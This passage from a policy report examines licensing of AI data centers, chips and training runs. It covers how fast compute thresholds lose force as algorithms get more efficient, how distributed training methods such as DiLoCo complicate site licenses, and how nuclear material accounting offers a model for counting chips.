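If the first model took 100,000 chips and the license requirement starts at 1,000 chips, R is 100. With g = 3, matching that model's capability takes fewer than 1,000 chips after 4.61 / 1.10 = 4.2 years. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates and for two of the proposed thresholds: the 20 megawatts in Senator Sanders's bill (about 14,300 H100s) and ControlAI's limit (about 100 H100s).

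| Annual fall in computation needed | Years until 14,300 chips are enough | Years until 1,000 chips are enough | Years until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.57 (Patel and Han) | 4.3 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| Factor of 3 (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Factor of 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Factor of 16 (MIRI, median) | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
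| Factor of 60 (MIRI, weighted average) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A threshold ten times stricter would last about two years longer if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, but only seven months longer if it falls by a factor of 60. The 20-megawatt threshold would last less than two years on every estimate except the lowest.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could get below the threshold nearly eight months sooner by training for 180 days instead of 90, which halves the number of chips needed. A threshold set in megawatts would become outdated even sooner. If computation per watt doubled every two years, the 4.2 years would shrink to 3.2.

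Some capable models are already small by these standards. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, released V3.2-Exp in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 3.8 × 10^24 operations, which about 1,200 H100s could perform in 90 days. MIRI forecast that by late September 2026 a developer would match the model's score on a widely used index of benchmarks with about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 60 H100s for 90 days. The critic in the comments forecast 3 × 10^23, or just under 100 chips. They disagreed about the method, but both expected the compute required to fall below even ControlAI's threshold within a year. Their forecasts concern benchmark scores, though, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill could fall at a different rate.

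### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula assumes that the requirement will keep falling at the rate researchers have measured. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies for 2012 to 2023. They compared modern components with older ones in small models and measured how much computation each saved. The changes they tested produced a combined gain of 7.9-fold, and the total was still under 100-fold after they added published estimates for improvements they had not tested.

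They then trained models of several sizes using the Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now used in most language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at an easy performance target to 29 at a harder one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computation typical of notable models in 2023, they got a 3,360-fold total gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

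If they are right, part of the measured progress came from developers using more computation, which let them benefit more from a few older inventions. Those inventions cannot further reduce the computation today's models need, because developers already use them. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture of experts, a Transformer variant that activates only part of the model at a time. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year as training runs get larger when it is compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer is a constant factor of 2. Projecting the past rate of 3 a year forward could therefore underestimate how long a size threshold will last. The objection has less force against MIRI's figures, which compare the computation that recent models of similar ability actually used.

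The evidence for this explanation is thin. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters (individual weights), and according to the Epoch AI essay, the results depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect in published data and found it negligible.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on computation, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress because some inventions show their value only in large runs. A facility license that slowed the growth of clusters might therefore also slow the rate at which its own threshold becomes outdated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favored large runs but suggests this may instead be because developers expected their computing power to grow and so looked for methods suited to large runs.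 If so, developers confined to small clusters might start finding methods that work well on them.

### Why large clusters may still reach new capabilities first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes the main argument for regulating large clusters even though old capabilities become cheaper. It distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency, adapting an idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone, including the companies with the most computing power, get more from what they already have.

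Suppose one company has 100,000 chips and a rival has 1,000. If efficiency rises by a factor of 6 each year, then after one year the rival can train what would previously have taken 6,000 chips, and the larger company can train what would have taken 600,000. The larger company is still a hundred times ahead and will normally be the first to find a new capability, whether useful or dangerous. The rival reaches the larger company's old position after 2.6 years. The times in the table are therefore also how much warning a government gets between a capability first appearing at a licensed site and reaching an unlicensed one.

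Large developers have also increased their lead by spending more and keeping their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing them can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". During that time, governments could require developers to share what they learn about a dangerous capability, and could prepare defenses. If a model can find flaws in software, its developer can use it to help repair them before weaker models can find them too. If a model can help design a pathogen, governments can tighten controls on laboratory equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

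A larger company's better model gives less protection when attack is easier than defense. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein model that may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The larger company's lead also shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more computing power would gain almost nothing there. If a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, the leader's model would give little protection once other developers reached that ceiling.

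### What developments since 2025 show

OpenAI's recent models show that the most capable model doesn't always come from the largest training run. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, pre-training. With GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI tried to improve by making pre-training larger. Many people found the model disappointing, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI news outlet Transformer.

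On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. If SemiAnalysis is right about the base model, GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5. A training computation threshold set between the two amounts would then have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable GPT-5. A facility license would have been more robust, because OpenAI used very large data centers for both models.

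According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Epoch AI doubts that this reflects real progress in one month, and xAI may have used its chips less efficiently. Even so, a regulator that assumed Grok 4's capability required all the computation xAI used would have set the threshold too high from the start.

Open models can shorten the warning time much further. In MIRI's wider dataset, the first model to score at least 65 on the index came out on 9 July 2025. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp passed that score on 29 September with far less training computation. The lag was less than three months, compared with 2.6 years in the example, and anyone who wanted the capability could download the model instead of training one. Passing the same score on one index doesn't prove that the models were equal in every skill. An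 American facility license could not have stopped the release, because it would not apply to a developer in China.

Some of this catching up depends on distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training computation. That 3 percent excludes the computation used to train the original, without which the smaller model could not have existed. A license for the large site could therefore require the developer to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk to train their own models, although nobody could enforce this condition once the developer had published the weights.

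Developers are also moving computation out of pre-training. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved as much on some tests as they would have with about ten times more training computation. Their longer answers make them more expensive to use. MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the second released about seven and a half months later. The newer model was better and took about a tenth of the training computation, but it cost more to run because it wrote much more text per answer.

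This shift creates a loophole in training thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training computation. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run. If a rule did the same, a developer could do more reinforcement learning and stay below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act avoids this by also counting fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A size threshold doesn't need a standard for measuring training computation because it counts the chips, whichever stage of training they are used for.

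Inference is harder to cover, because someone with a small cluster can make a model more capable by letting it work longer. The extra cost may not deter an attacker. MIRI cites an experiment in which language models produced working software attacks for about $24 each. But *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper (Barnett, 2026), points out that reaching a dangerous level of capability may still require one of the large clusters that a government already monitors, if it takes a great deal of inference.

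### Lowering the threshold

The simplest response is to lower the size threshold as efficiency rises. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating any computation threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and including a way to update it. Legislators can use the formula to work out how much margin they need. If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips today and that number falls by a factor of 6 a year, a threshold meant to last two years has to be 36 times lower, or about 2,800 chips. A threshold meant to last five years would have to be about 13 chips.

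Frequent revision would allow a smaller margin, but making regulations takes time. If the computation required falls by a factor of 6 a year, it falls nearly fifteenfold during an 18-month revision. A law could instead lower the threshold automatically each year and let the regulator delay the change if new evidence suggested slower progress. Even automatic reductions would work only for a limited period. Starting from 100,000 chips, the requirement would reach a single chip after about ten and a half years at a factor of 3 a year, or six and a half at a factor of 6. Barnett thinks regulation based on computation would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The regulator would struggle long before that, when it had to license ordinary computer rooms.

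The regulator would also have to decide whether to lower the threshold at all. If the main danger comes from the most advanced models, as Pilz and colleagues assume, the threshold could rise with the computation used in the largest training runs, which grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year between 2010 and May 2024. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, the threshold has to fall by a factor of 3 or more a year. After two years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of at least 144. A government worried about both dangers could keep strict conditions for the largest sites and require only registration and customer checks at smaller ones.

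### Using tests to reset the threshold

A capability trigger applies extra rules once tests show that a model can do something dangerous. It cannot replace the size threshold for an unbuilt data center, but the regulator could use test results from licensed sites to decide when to change that threshold for everyone else. If a developer found that a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could carry out a serious cyberattack, the regulator could use that figure to estimate how soon smaller sites might be able to train a model with the same capability. It could then lower the threshold or set a deadline for preparing defenses.

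This only works if the tests find the capability, and Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss some dangerous abilities until after release. Abilities can also appear abruptly as training compute increases. During the development of GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and performance rose sharply only at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Publishing a discovery also has a drawback, because other developers learn that the capability is within reach. A regulator might therefore want to receive the results in confidence, but software companies and hospitals would then have less information to help them prepare.

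### Restricting research

Governments could also try to slow algorithmic improvements. Barnett argues that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require restricting some research into general AI capabilities, because a new method is almost impossible to take back once people know it, whereas a government can still find and close a data center. A treaty proposal from MIRI includes such restrictions.

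A facility license would do little to enforce a research ban. The largest training runs in Patel and Han's experiments would each take about seven hours on a single H100. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which is more feasible while few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and AI systems may take over more of the research. If most progress comes from better data, as Patel and Han found for small models, a ban would also have to cover cleaning and selecting text, which many ordinary businesses do.

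Licenses might slow algorithmic progress with a narrower restriction, requiring approval for experiments on large clusters and leaving small-scale research alone. Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so developers need large experiments to find out which are worth using. The requirement would slow the leading developers more than those trying to catch up, who can copy what has already worked. Pilz and colleagues mention moratoria on specific areas of research only for models so dangerous that oversight and defenses would not be enough. That limit is reasonable because restrictions on research are intrusive and their effect would be uncertain.

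### What happened when uranium enrichment became smaller

Reactor regulators do not have to keep resetting their thresholds as technology improves, because the physics of fission does not change. Enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium for reactors or weapons, are a fairer comparison to data centers because their technology has become much more compact.

Early American uranium enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The first large one, K-25 in Tennessee, covered more than 40 acres and needed an enormous amount of electricity. Gas centrifuges, which separate the uranium by spinning it at high speed, use about one-fiftieth of the electricity for the same amount of enrichment and fit into much smaller buildings. Iran built a plant for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and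 the United States, Britain and France revealed it in 2009.

Enrichment improved much more slowly than AI has. K-25 began operating in 1945, and the last American diffusion plant did not close until 2013. At a factor of 6 a year, AI training would become fifty times more efficient in a little over two years. The amount of separation needed to turn natural uranium into weapons material also stayed the same, and only the cost of separation fell. Centrifuges are therefore more like better chips than better algorithms. In AI, chips improve while the amount of computation needed for a given capability also falls.

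International inspectors account for the uranium at enrichment plants, and exporting countries restrict centrifuge parts and the special materials needed to make them. Governments have relied on these controls rather than on the size of plants. The controls have made secret plants harder to build but have not prevented them. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A government that tracks AI chips would have the same difficulty, because an employee can take training methods to another country without taking any hardware.

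## Licensing a training run spread over several sites

The thresholds discussed so far assume that each training run takes place at one site. If a developer can split a run, several smaller data centers can do the work of one large cluster, and a regulator that closes one stops only part of the run. Whether this is practical depends mainly on how much data the sites must exchange, and since 2023 researchers have found ways to exchange far less.

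### Why training has favored one place

To train a model quickly, a developer makes many copies of it and gives each copy different data. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so a group of chips holds each copy. After each batch, the groups average their computed changes to the weights and apply the result to every copy, so all the copies start the next step identical. Engineers call this data parallelism. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain that it is also the usual way to divide a run between data centers.

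At each of the many thousands of steps in a run, the groups of chips exchange one number for every weight in the model. They cannot start the next step until the exchange is finished, so one slow cable or faulty chip can hold up every group. Developers have therefore put the chips in one place and connected them with the fastest networking they could buy.

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 400 billion parameters on two campuses, each with enough chips for its own copy. At 2 bytes per parameter, each exchange involves 800 gigabytes, or 6,400 gigabits. A link of 100 gigabits per second would need 64 seconds to carry it. If the computation for one step takes 20 seconds, the chips are busy for this share of the time:

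share of time busy = computing time ÷ (computing time + exchange time)

If the campuses exchange data after every step, the share of time they spend computing is 20 ÷ 84, or about 24 percent, and together they would do less work than one campus alone. If they exchange data only after every 100 steps, the share is 2,000 ÷ 2,064, and the company loses about 3 percent of its computing time.

The company could also buy a faster link. It would need about 2,900 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time while exchanging data at every step. That is a lot of capacity, but a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on a campus may be able to afford it.

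More sites make each exchange slower. In a common method, the data passes around a ring of n sites, and the time is proportional to 2(n − 1)/n. This is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, so eight sites with the same links would need 112 seconds per exchange instead of 64.

### Training with fewer exchanges

If the campuses wait 100 steps between exchanges, their copies of the model drift apart, because each has learned from different data. Simply averaging two models that have drifted apart can produce a worse model than either. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that for small language models, a careful way of combining the copies avoids most of this loss. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, repeats four steps:

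1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone on its own share of the data, typically for 500 steps.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights to find out how far it has moved.
3. The sites average these differences.
4. They use the average to update the starting weights, and every site continues from the result.

With M sites, the average in the third step is:

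average change = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (starting weights − site's new weights)

The update in the fourth step also has momentum, meaning it continues partly in the direction of earlier updates. This worked much better than plain averaging.

In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight groups of chips. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of data and computation, even though the groups communicated 500 times less often. Perplexity was 2.9 percent higher when the groups communicated every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50. The largest model they tried had 400 million parameters, a thousandth of the size in the two-campus example.

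DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once, so the link has to carry a large burst of data while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes that reduce this wait. The sites send one part of the model at a time, keep training while it is in transit, and shorten each number they send to 4 bits. In the two-campus example, shortening the numbers alone would cut the exchange from 800 gigabytes to 200, which the link could carry in 16 seconds. The campuses would already be working on the next step, so they would lose almost no time. However, each update is slightly out of date when it arrives.

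In a simulation, this method kept the chips busy 95 percent of the time with links of only 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while data-parallel training needed 100 to 300. The required bandwidth hardly grew between models with 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for the exchange. In their actual training runs, Douillard and colleagues used models with at most 4 billion parameters and normally only two groups of chips.

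Both methods still require the sites to keep pace with one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each site trains at its own speed and sends its changes to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others keep training, and the failed site can copy the current model from one of them when it returns.

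The new method was meant mainly to cope with broken hardware. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight independent groups of chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional training, even when it could continue without the failed chips. The two methods produced about equally good models. At 9 billion parameters, the largest size in this comparison, the new method averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for conventional training.

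Quality can suffer as the number of sites grows. The changes from different sites point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out when averaged. The average of M changes is only about 1/√M as long as each one, or a quarter as long with 16 sites. Douillard, Rush and colleagues therefore average the lengths and the directions separately. This raised the average image score of a 2-billion-parameter model trained by 16 groups from 28.2 to 33.6, still below the 37.6 scored with eight groups. The text scores were almost identical. The team expects larger models and more training data to reduce the loss of quality, but nobody has published a test of this at frontier scale.

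These methods reduce the exchanges between copies of a model but not the more frequent ones between chips that share a copy. Kryś and colleagues consider it an open question whether similar savings are possible between those chips. Each site therefore normally needs enough chips to hold the whole model during training, so even a small site is a cluster of expensive chips. With a standard training method that stores 12 bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters would fill the memory of 60 H100s, not counting intermediate results.

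### What developers have trained this way

The Decoupled DiLoCo team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters using eight groups of chips spread over four regions of the United States. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a company blog post, reports that links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second were enough, and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The technical paper calls the speed comparison "somewhat contrived" because the team had not reserved extra network capacity, as a company would for a large conventional run. More usefully, the scattered groups trained about as fast as groups using the same method in one data center.

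Other developers have trained larger models over the ordinary internet, using chips that belong to many people. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters and compares it with two earlier internet projects and two models trained in conventional clusters. The computation column below uses a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

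| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience (first run) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
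| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

INTELLECT-1, a 2024 training run, used up to 112 H100s in 14 places. Its participants exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, according to Kryś and colleagues. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026, and Lidin and colleagues call it the largest run of its kind by computation and model size. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and could join or leave without approval. Participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold.

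Covenant-72B shows that training over the internet can produce a model about as good as one trained on a conventional cluster with a similar amount of computation. It scored higher than LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU but lower on several tests of common sense. The comparison is loose because the two models had different training data and Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023.

Training Covenant-72B also took far less computation than training a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, about 140 times as many. On this report's assumptions about H100s, about 150 of the chips in a single room could have matched Covenant-72B's computation in 90 days. Training over the internet let strangers pool their chips, but it did not yet give them the capacity of a large data center.

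Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that the computation used in such runs has grown about 20-fold a year. It concludes that a frontier run over the internet is technically feasible, but that the groups attempting one are unlikely to gather enough chips before the end of the decade. Money is one obstacle. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading startups in the field had raised about $145 million. That would pay for less than 4 megawatts of capacity at the $38 billion per gigawatt used earlier for large data centers.

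Volunteers could contribute hardware that the startups don't have to buy. The best-known precedent is Folding@home, a scientific project that had about 280,000 graphics processors from volunteers at its peak and passed 10^18 FLOP/s. That is the nominal speed of only 1,000 H100s, and Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training is a different kind of work, so the same machines might contribute even less. Volunteers are also limited by their home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI. At that speed, sending the 800 gigabytes from the two-campus example would take about 30 hours without compression.

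### Large campuses that work together

Large companies have a different reason to divide a training run, because few places can supply enough electricity for the largest runs. Kryś and colleagues put the demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well over 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A company that cannot get a power connection of that size can divide the run among sites with smaller connections.

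By 2025, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google had done the same with Gemini 1.5, although neither had disclosed how far apart the data centers were. Buildings on neighboring plots would be much easier to connect than campuses in different states. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. With links like these, a company might not need low-communication training.

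Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) sketched a 10-gigawatt training run over sites spread across thousands of kilometers. Its summary mentions a dozen sites, while Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes the study's example as 23 large data centers connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Both papers consider such a run technically feasible. Epoch AI nevertheless expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, and its *Power demands of frontier AI training* notes that companies still planned several such sites by 2030.

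A run on this scale would still need facility licenses. If 23 sites shared 10 gigawatts equally, each would have about 435 megawatts, far more than any size threshold proposed so far. The regulator could approve every building before construction and inspect it afterward. But a license for one building would no longer cover the whole training run, and several operating conditions would have to change.

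Notice of large runs is the simplest example. If four campuses share a run of 10^26 operations equally, each performs 2.5 × 10^25. If each operator reported only its own chips' work, none would report a run as large as 10^26. The developer would therefore have to give the notice, stating the total and naming every site. The regulator could then check the notice against usage records from all four campuses, though this would be harder if the campuses belonged to different companies.

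The weights would also need protection in more places. In the DiLoCo methods, every site has a complete copy of the model, so a thief could choose the site with the weakest security. The regulator also could not limit these sites to a very slow outside connection. Google used a link of 2 to 5 gigabits per second for its 12-billion-parameter run, and a link that fast could carry a two-terabyte model in about one to two hours. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take 18 days. A license could instead require a private link that connects only licensed sites, with controls at both ends on what passes through it.

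Shutdown is the part of licensing that changes most when a training run is spread over several sites. With conventional data-parallel training, cutting off one site would interrupt the whole run, at least until the developer rearranged the work. Decoupled DiLoCo is designed to survive the loss of a site, so the others would continue automatically. If a regulator closed one of eight equal sites, the remaining seven would have seven-eighths of the computing capacity and a current copy of the model.

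An order to stop the run would have to reach every site at about the same time, because each site could go on training its own copy even if the central program that combines the updates were stopped. This is manageable if all the sites are in one country and the regulator knows where they are. If some are abroad, the regulator would need another government's help to stop training there.

Reactor regulators do not face this problem, because an operator cannot divide one chain reaction between distant sites. The neutrons released when one atom splits have to reach other fuel nearby to keep the reaction going. A utility can build four reactors instead of one, but each has its own chain reaction, and if one reactor is shut down, the other three cannot continue its reaction.

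### Many small sites

Training runs divided among small sites are harder to regulate through licensing, because some or all of the sites may not need a license. Under the earlier assumptions, a cluster that can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days uses about 45 megawatts. Three 15-megawatt sites could do the same work with some loss of efficiency, and each would fall below the 20-megawatt threshold in Senator Sanders's bill. The bill might still cover them, depending on who owns them and how a court interprets its language on connected sites.

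If none of the sites needs a license, the regulator can't refuse construction, and it has no inspectors on site, no usage records and no tested way to stop the work. It may not even know that the training run exists. A rule aimed at very large buildings would then work best on companies that weren't trying to avoid it.

Kryś and colleagues call one version of this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. A developer divides a run into parallel parts and rents chips for them from different cloud providers, so each provider sees only a moderate-sized customer. The customer checks proposed by Egan and Heim would add up a customer's use at one provider but not across several. Kryś and colleagues think providers might detect a divided run from their network records if they shared information. They also say work on customer checks and monitoring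 is not advancing fast enough to deal with the risk.

Rahman finds, in a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments, that a well-resourced developer could exceed existing legal training thresholds using only sites too small for any proposed registration rule to cover, though training would become less efficient as the run grew. This is a reason to track chips as well as buildings.

A company that splits a training run across sites still has managers whom a court can order to stop. Kryś and colleagues are also concerned about projects in which many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge. They reserve "decentralised" for these projects and "distributed" for runs that one organization coordinates at several sites. In a fully decentralized project, the participants' software would find new members, check their work and replace any that left. The authorities could close one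 participant's computer room after another without finding anyone who could end the run. People who work on decentralized AI recognize this as the "no off-switch" problem.

No project had reached that point when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, and Covenant-72B still had central parts in 2026. Its participants uploaded their updates to storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company. A program called a validator tested whether each update improved the model and selected which ones to use. A government with authority over Cloudflare or the people running the validator could have interrupted the project without finding every participant. The developers could probably replace either part, but not instantly.

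Low-communication training does not reduce the computation that a model needs. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead, since those companies can adopt any useful method that a decentralized project invents. They also think export controls on chips will remain useful.

The largest companies may have less of an advantage in post-training, the later stages of training, which include reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues consider post-training particularly suitable for scattered hardware because it can work well with limited communication. Early results were not impressive. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model post-trained in this way, appeared to perform worse than the model it started from, though the cause may have been the training method in general rather than the scattered hardware. But post-training has produced much of the recent progress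 in frontier models, and a group that starts from a published model can skip the pre-training that would need a large cluster.

Decentralized projects also have benefits that a license requirement could destroy. They let people without a data center help build a model, which could reduce the power of a few large companies. They might also let hospitals or other owners of private data contribute to training without handing the data over. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if these projects stay well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve in time.

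The case for leaving internet training runs unlicensed is weaker if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the 10^25 operations at which the European Union's extra duties begin. Epoch AI estimates that the largest internet runs have grown 20-fold each year. If they did so again, the next one would come close to that threshold, though still far behind the frontier.

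## Adding licenses for chips and training runs to the site license

Nuclear regulators license nuclear material as well as the sites that use it, because a site license cannot stop someone from stealing material or using it at a place the regulator doesn't know about. Under Part 70 of the NRC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company in the United States needs a license to own, acquire, possess, use or transfer special nuclear material. The NRC's *Draft OMB Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 70* defines this material as plutonium, or uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the license also bans the company from using the material to build an atomic weapon or any part of one.

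Part 74 makes license holders keep track of the material. They document every transfer and report any loss or theft. The NRC's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* also lists status reports and summaries of each physical inventory. The basic check is the same as a shop's stocktaking:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Nobody can measure powders and liquids exactly, so a small difference is normal, but a large one leads to an investigation.

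The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities in most countries and checks their accounts in a similar way. It judges losses against a "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make one nuclear bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors use these figures to determine how small a loss they must be able to detect.

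### Whether chips can be counted like uranium

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips with uranium because both are difficult to produce and come from few suppliers. Each item that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. A regulator could therefore start counting chips at the factory. Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so the count could leave out phones and ordinary computers.

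Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one way, because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. But there are very many of them; by Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest data centers alone have the capacity of about 4.9 million H100s. If their owners lost track of 0.1 percent of that capacity, the missing chips would be equivalent to about 4,900 H100s, more than the 3,200 needed to perform 10^25 operations in 90 days.

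A significant quantity of chips is also hard to define. A developer with more time needs fewer chips, whereas a bomb needs the same amount of uranium however long its makers take. On the assumptions used in earlier examples, 320 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in 90 days, and 80 can do so in a year. Better algorithms would also lower the number. If they cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, a training run that needs 320 chips now would need 36 in two years.

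The biggest difference between chips and reactor fuel is that using a chip leaves no physical record. Reactor fuel changes as it is used, so inspectors can compare spent fuel with the operator's account of how the reactor ran. A chip used to train a forbidden model is physically the same as one used to forecast the weather.

### What chip and run licenses would add

A chip register would help regulators find sites too small to spot in satellite images, and track chips that a company moves after losing its facility license. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and having producers and sellers report every transfer. The register could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible, and random audits would check whether the records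 were accurate.

Suppose a data center has 20,000 registered H100s, receives 5,000 more and sends 1,000 away for destruction. Inspectors should find 24,000. If they find 23,600, the 400 missing chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. Inspectors might never notice the loss under a facility license alone, because the building would still be well below its approved capacity.

Chips that companies sold before the register began are harder to include in it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for three clusters that could each perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Registering only new chips would miss this stock, which would become a smaller share of the world's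 computing power over time but remain just as capable.

The regulator could also add up capacity by owner instead of by building. This would settle whether ten chips in each of ten buildings count as 100, which ControlAI's plan leaves open. The table shows why counting by owner matters, even with a threshold as low as the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose. They put the price of that many at about $500,000 in 2025. The table's figures ignore any efficiency lost by splitting the work.

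| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Sites with 16 H100s each | Approximate price of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 20 | $10 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 200 | $100 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 2,000 | $1 billion |

If the law counted all of a company's chips together, one company with 20 small rooms would need a license, but 20 companies with one room each would not. Scher and colleagues address this by treating chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links of more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same task. Google's training run across four regions used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so its sites would have counted as one cluster only because they worked on the same task. To check for that, inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing.

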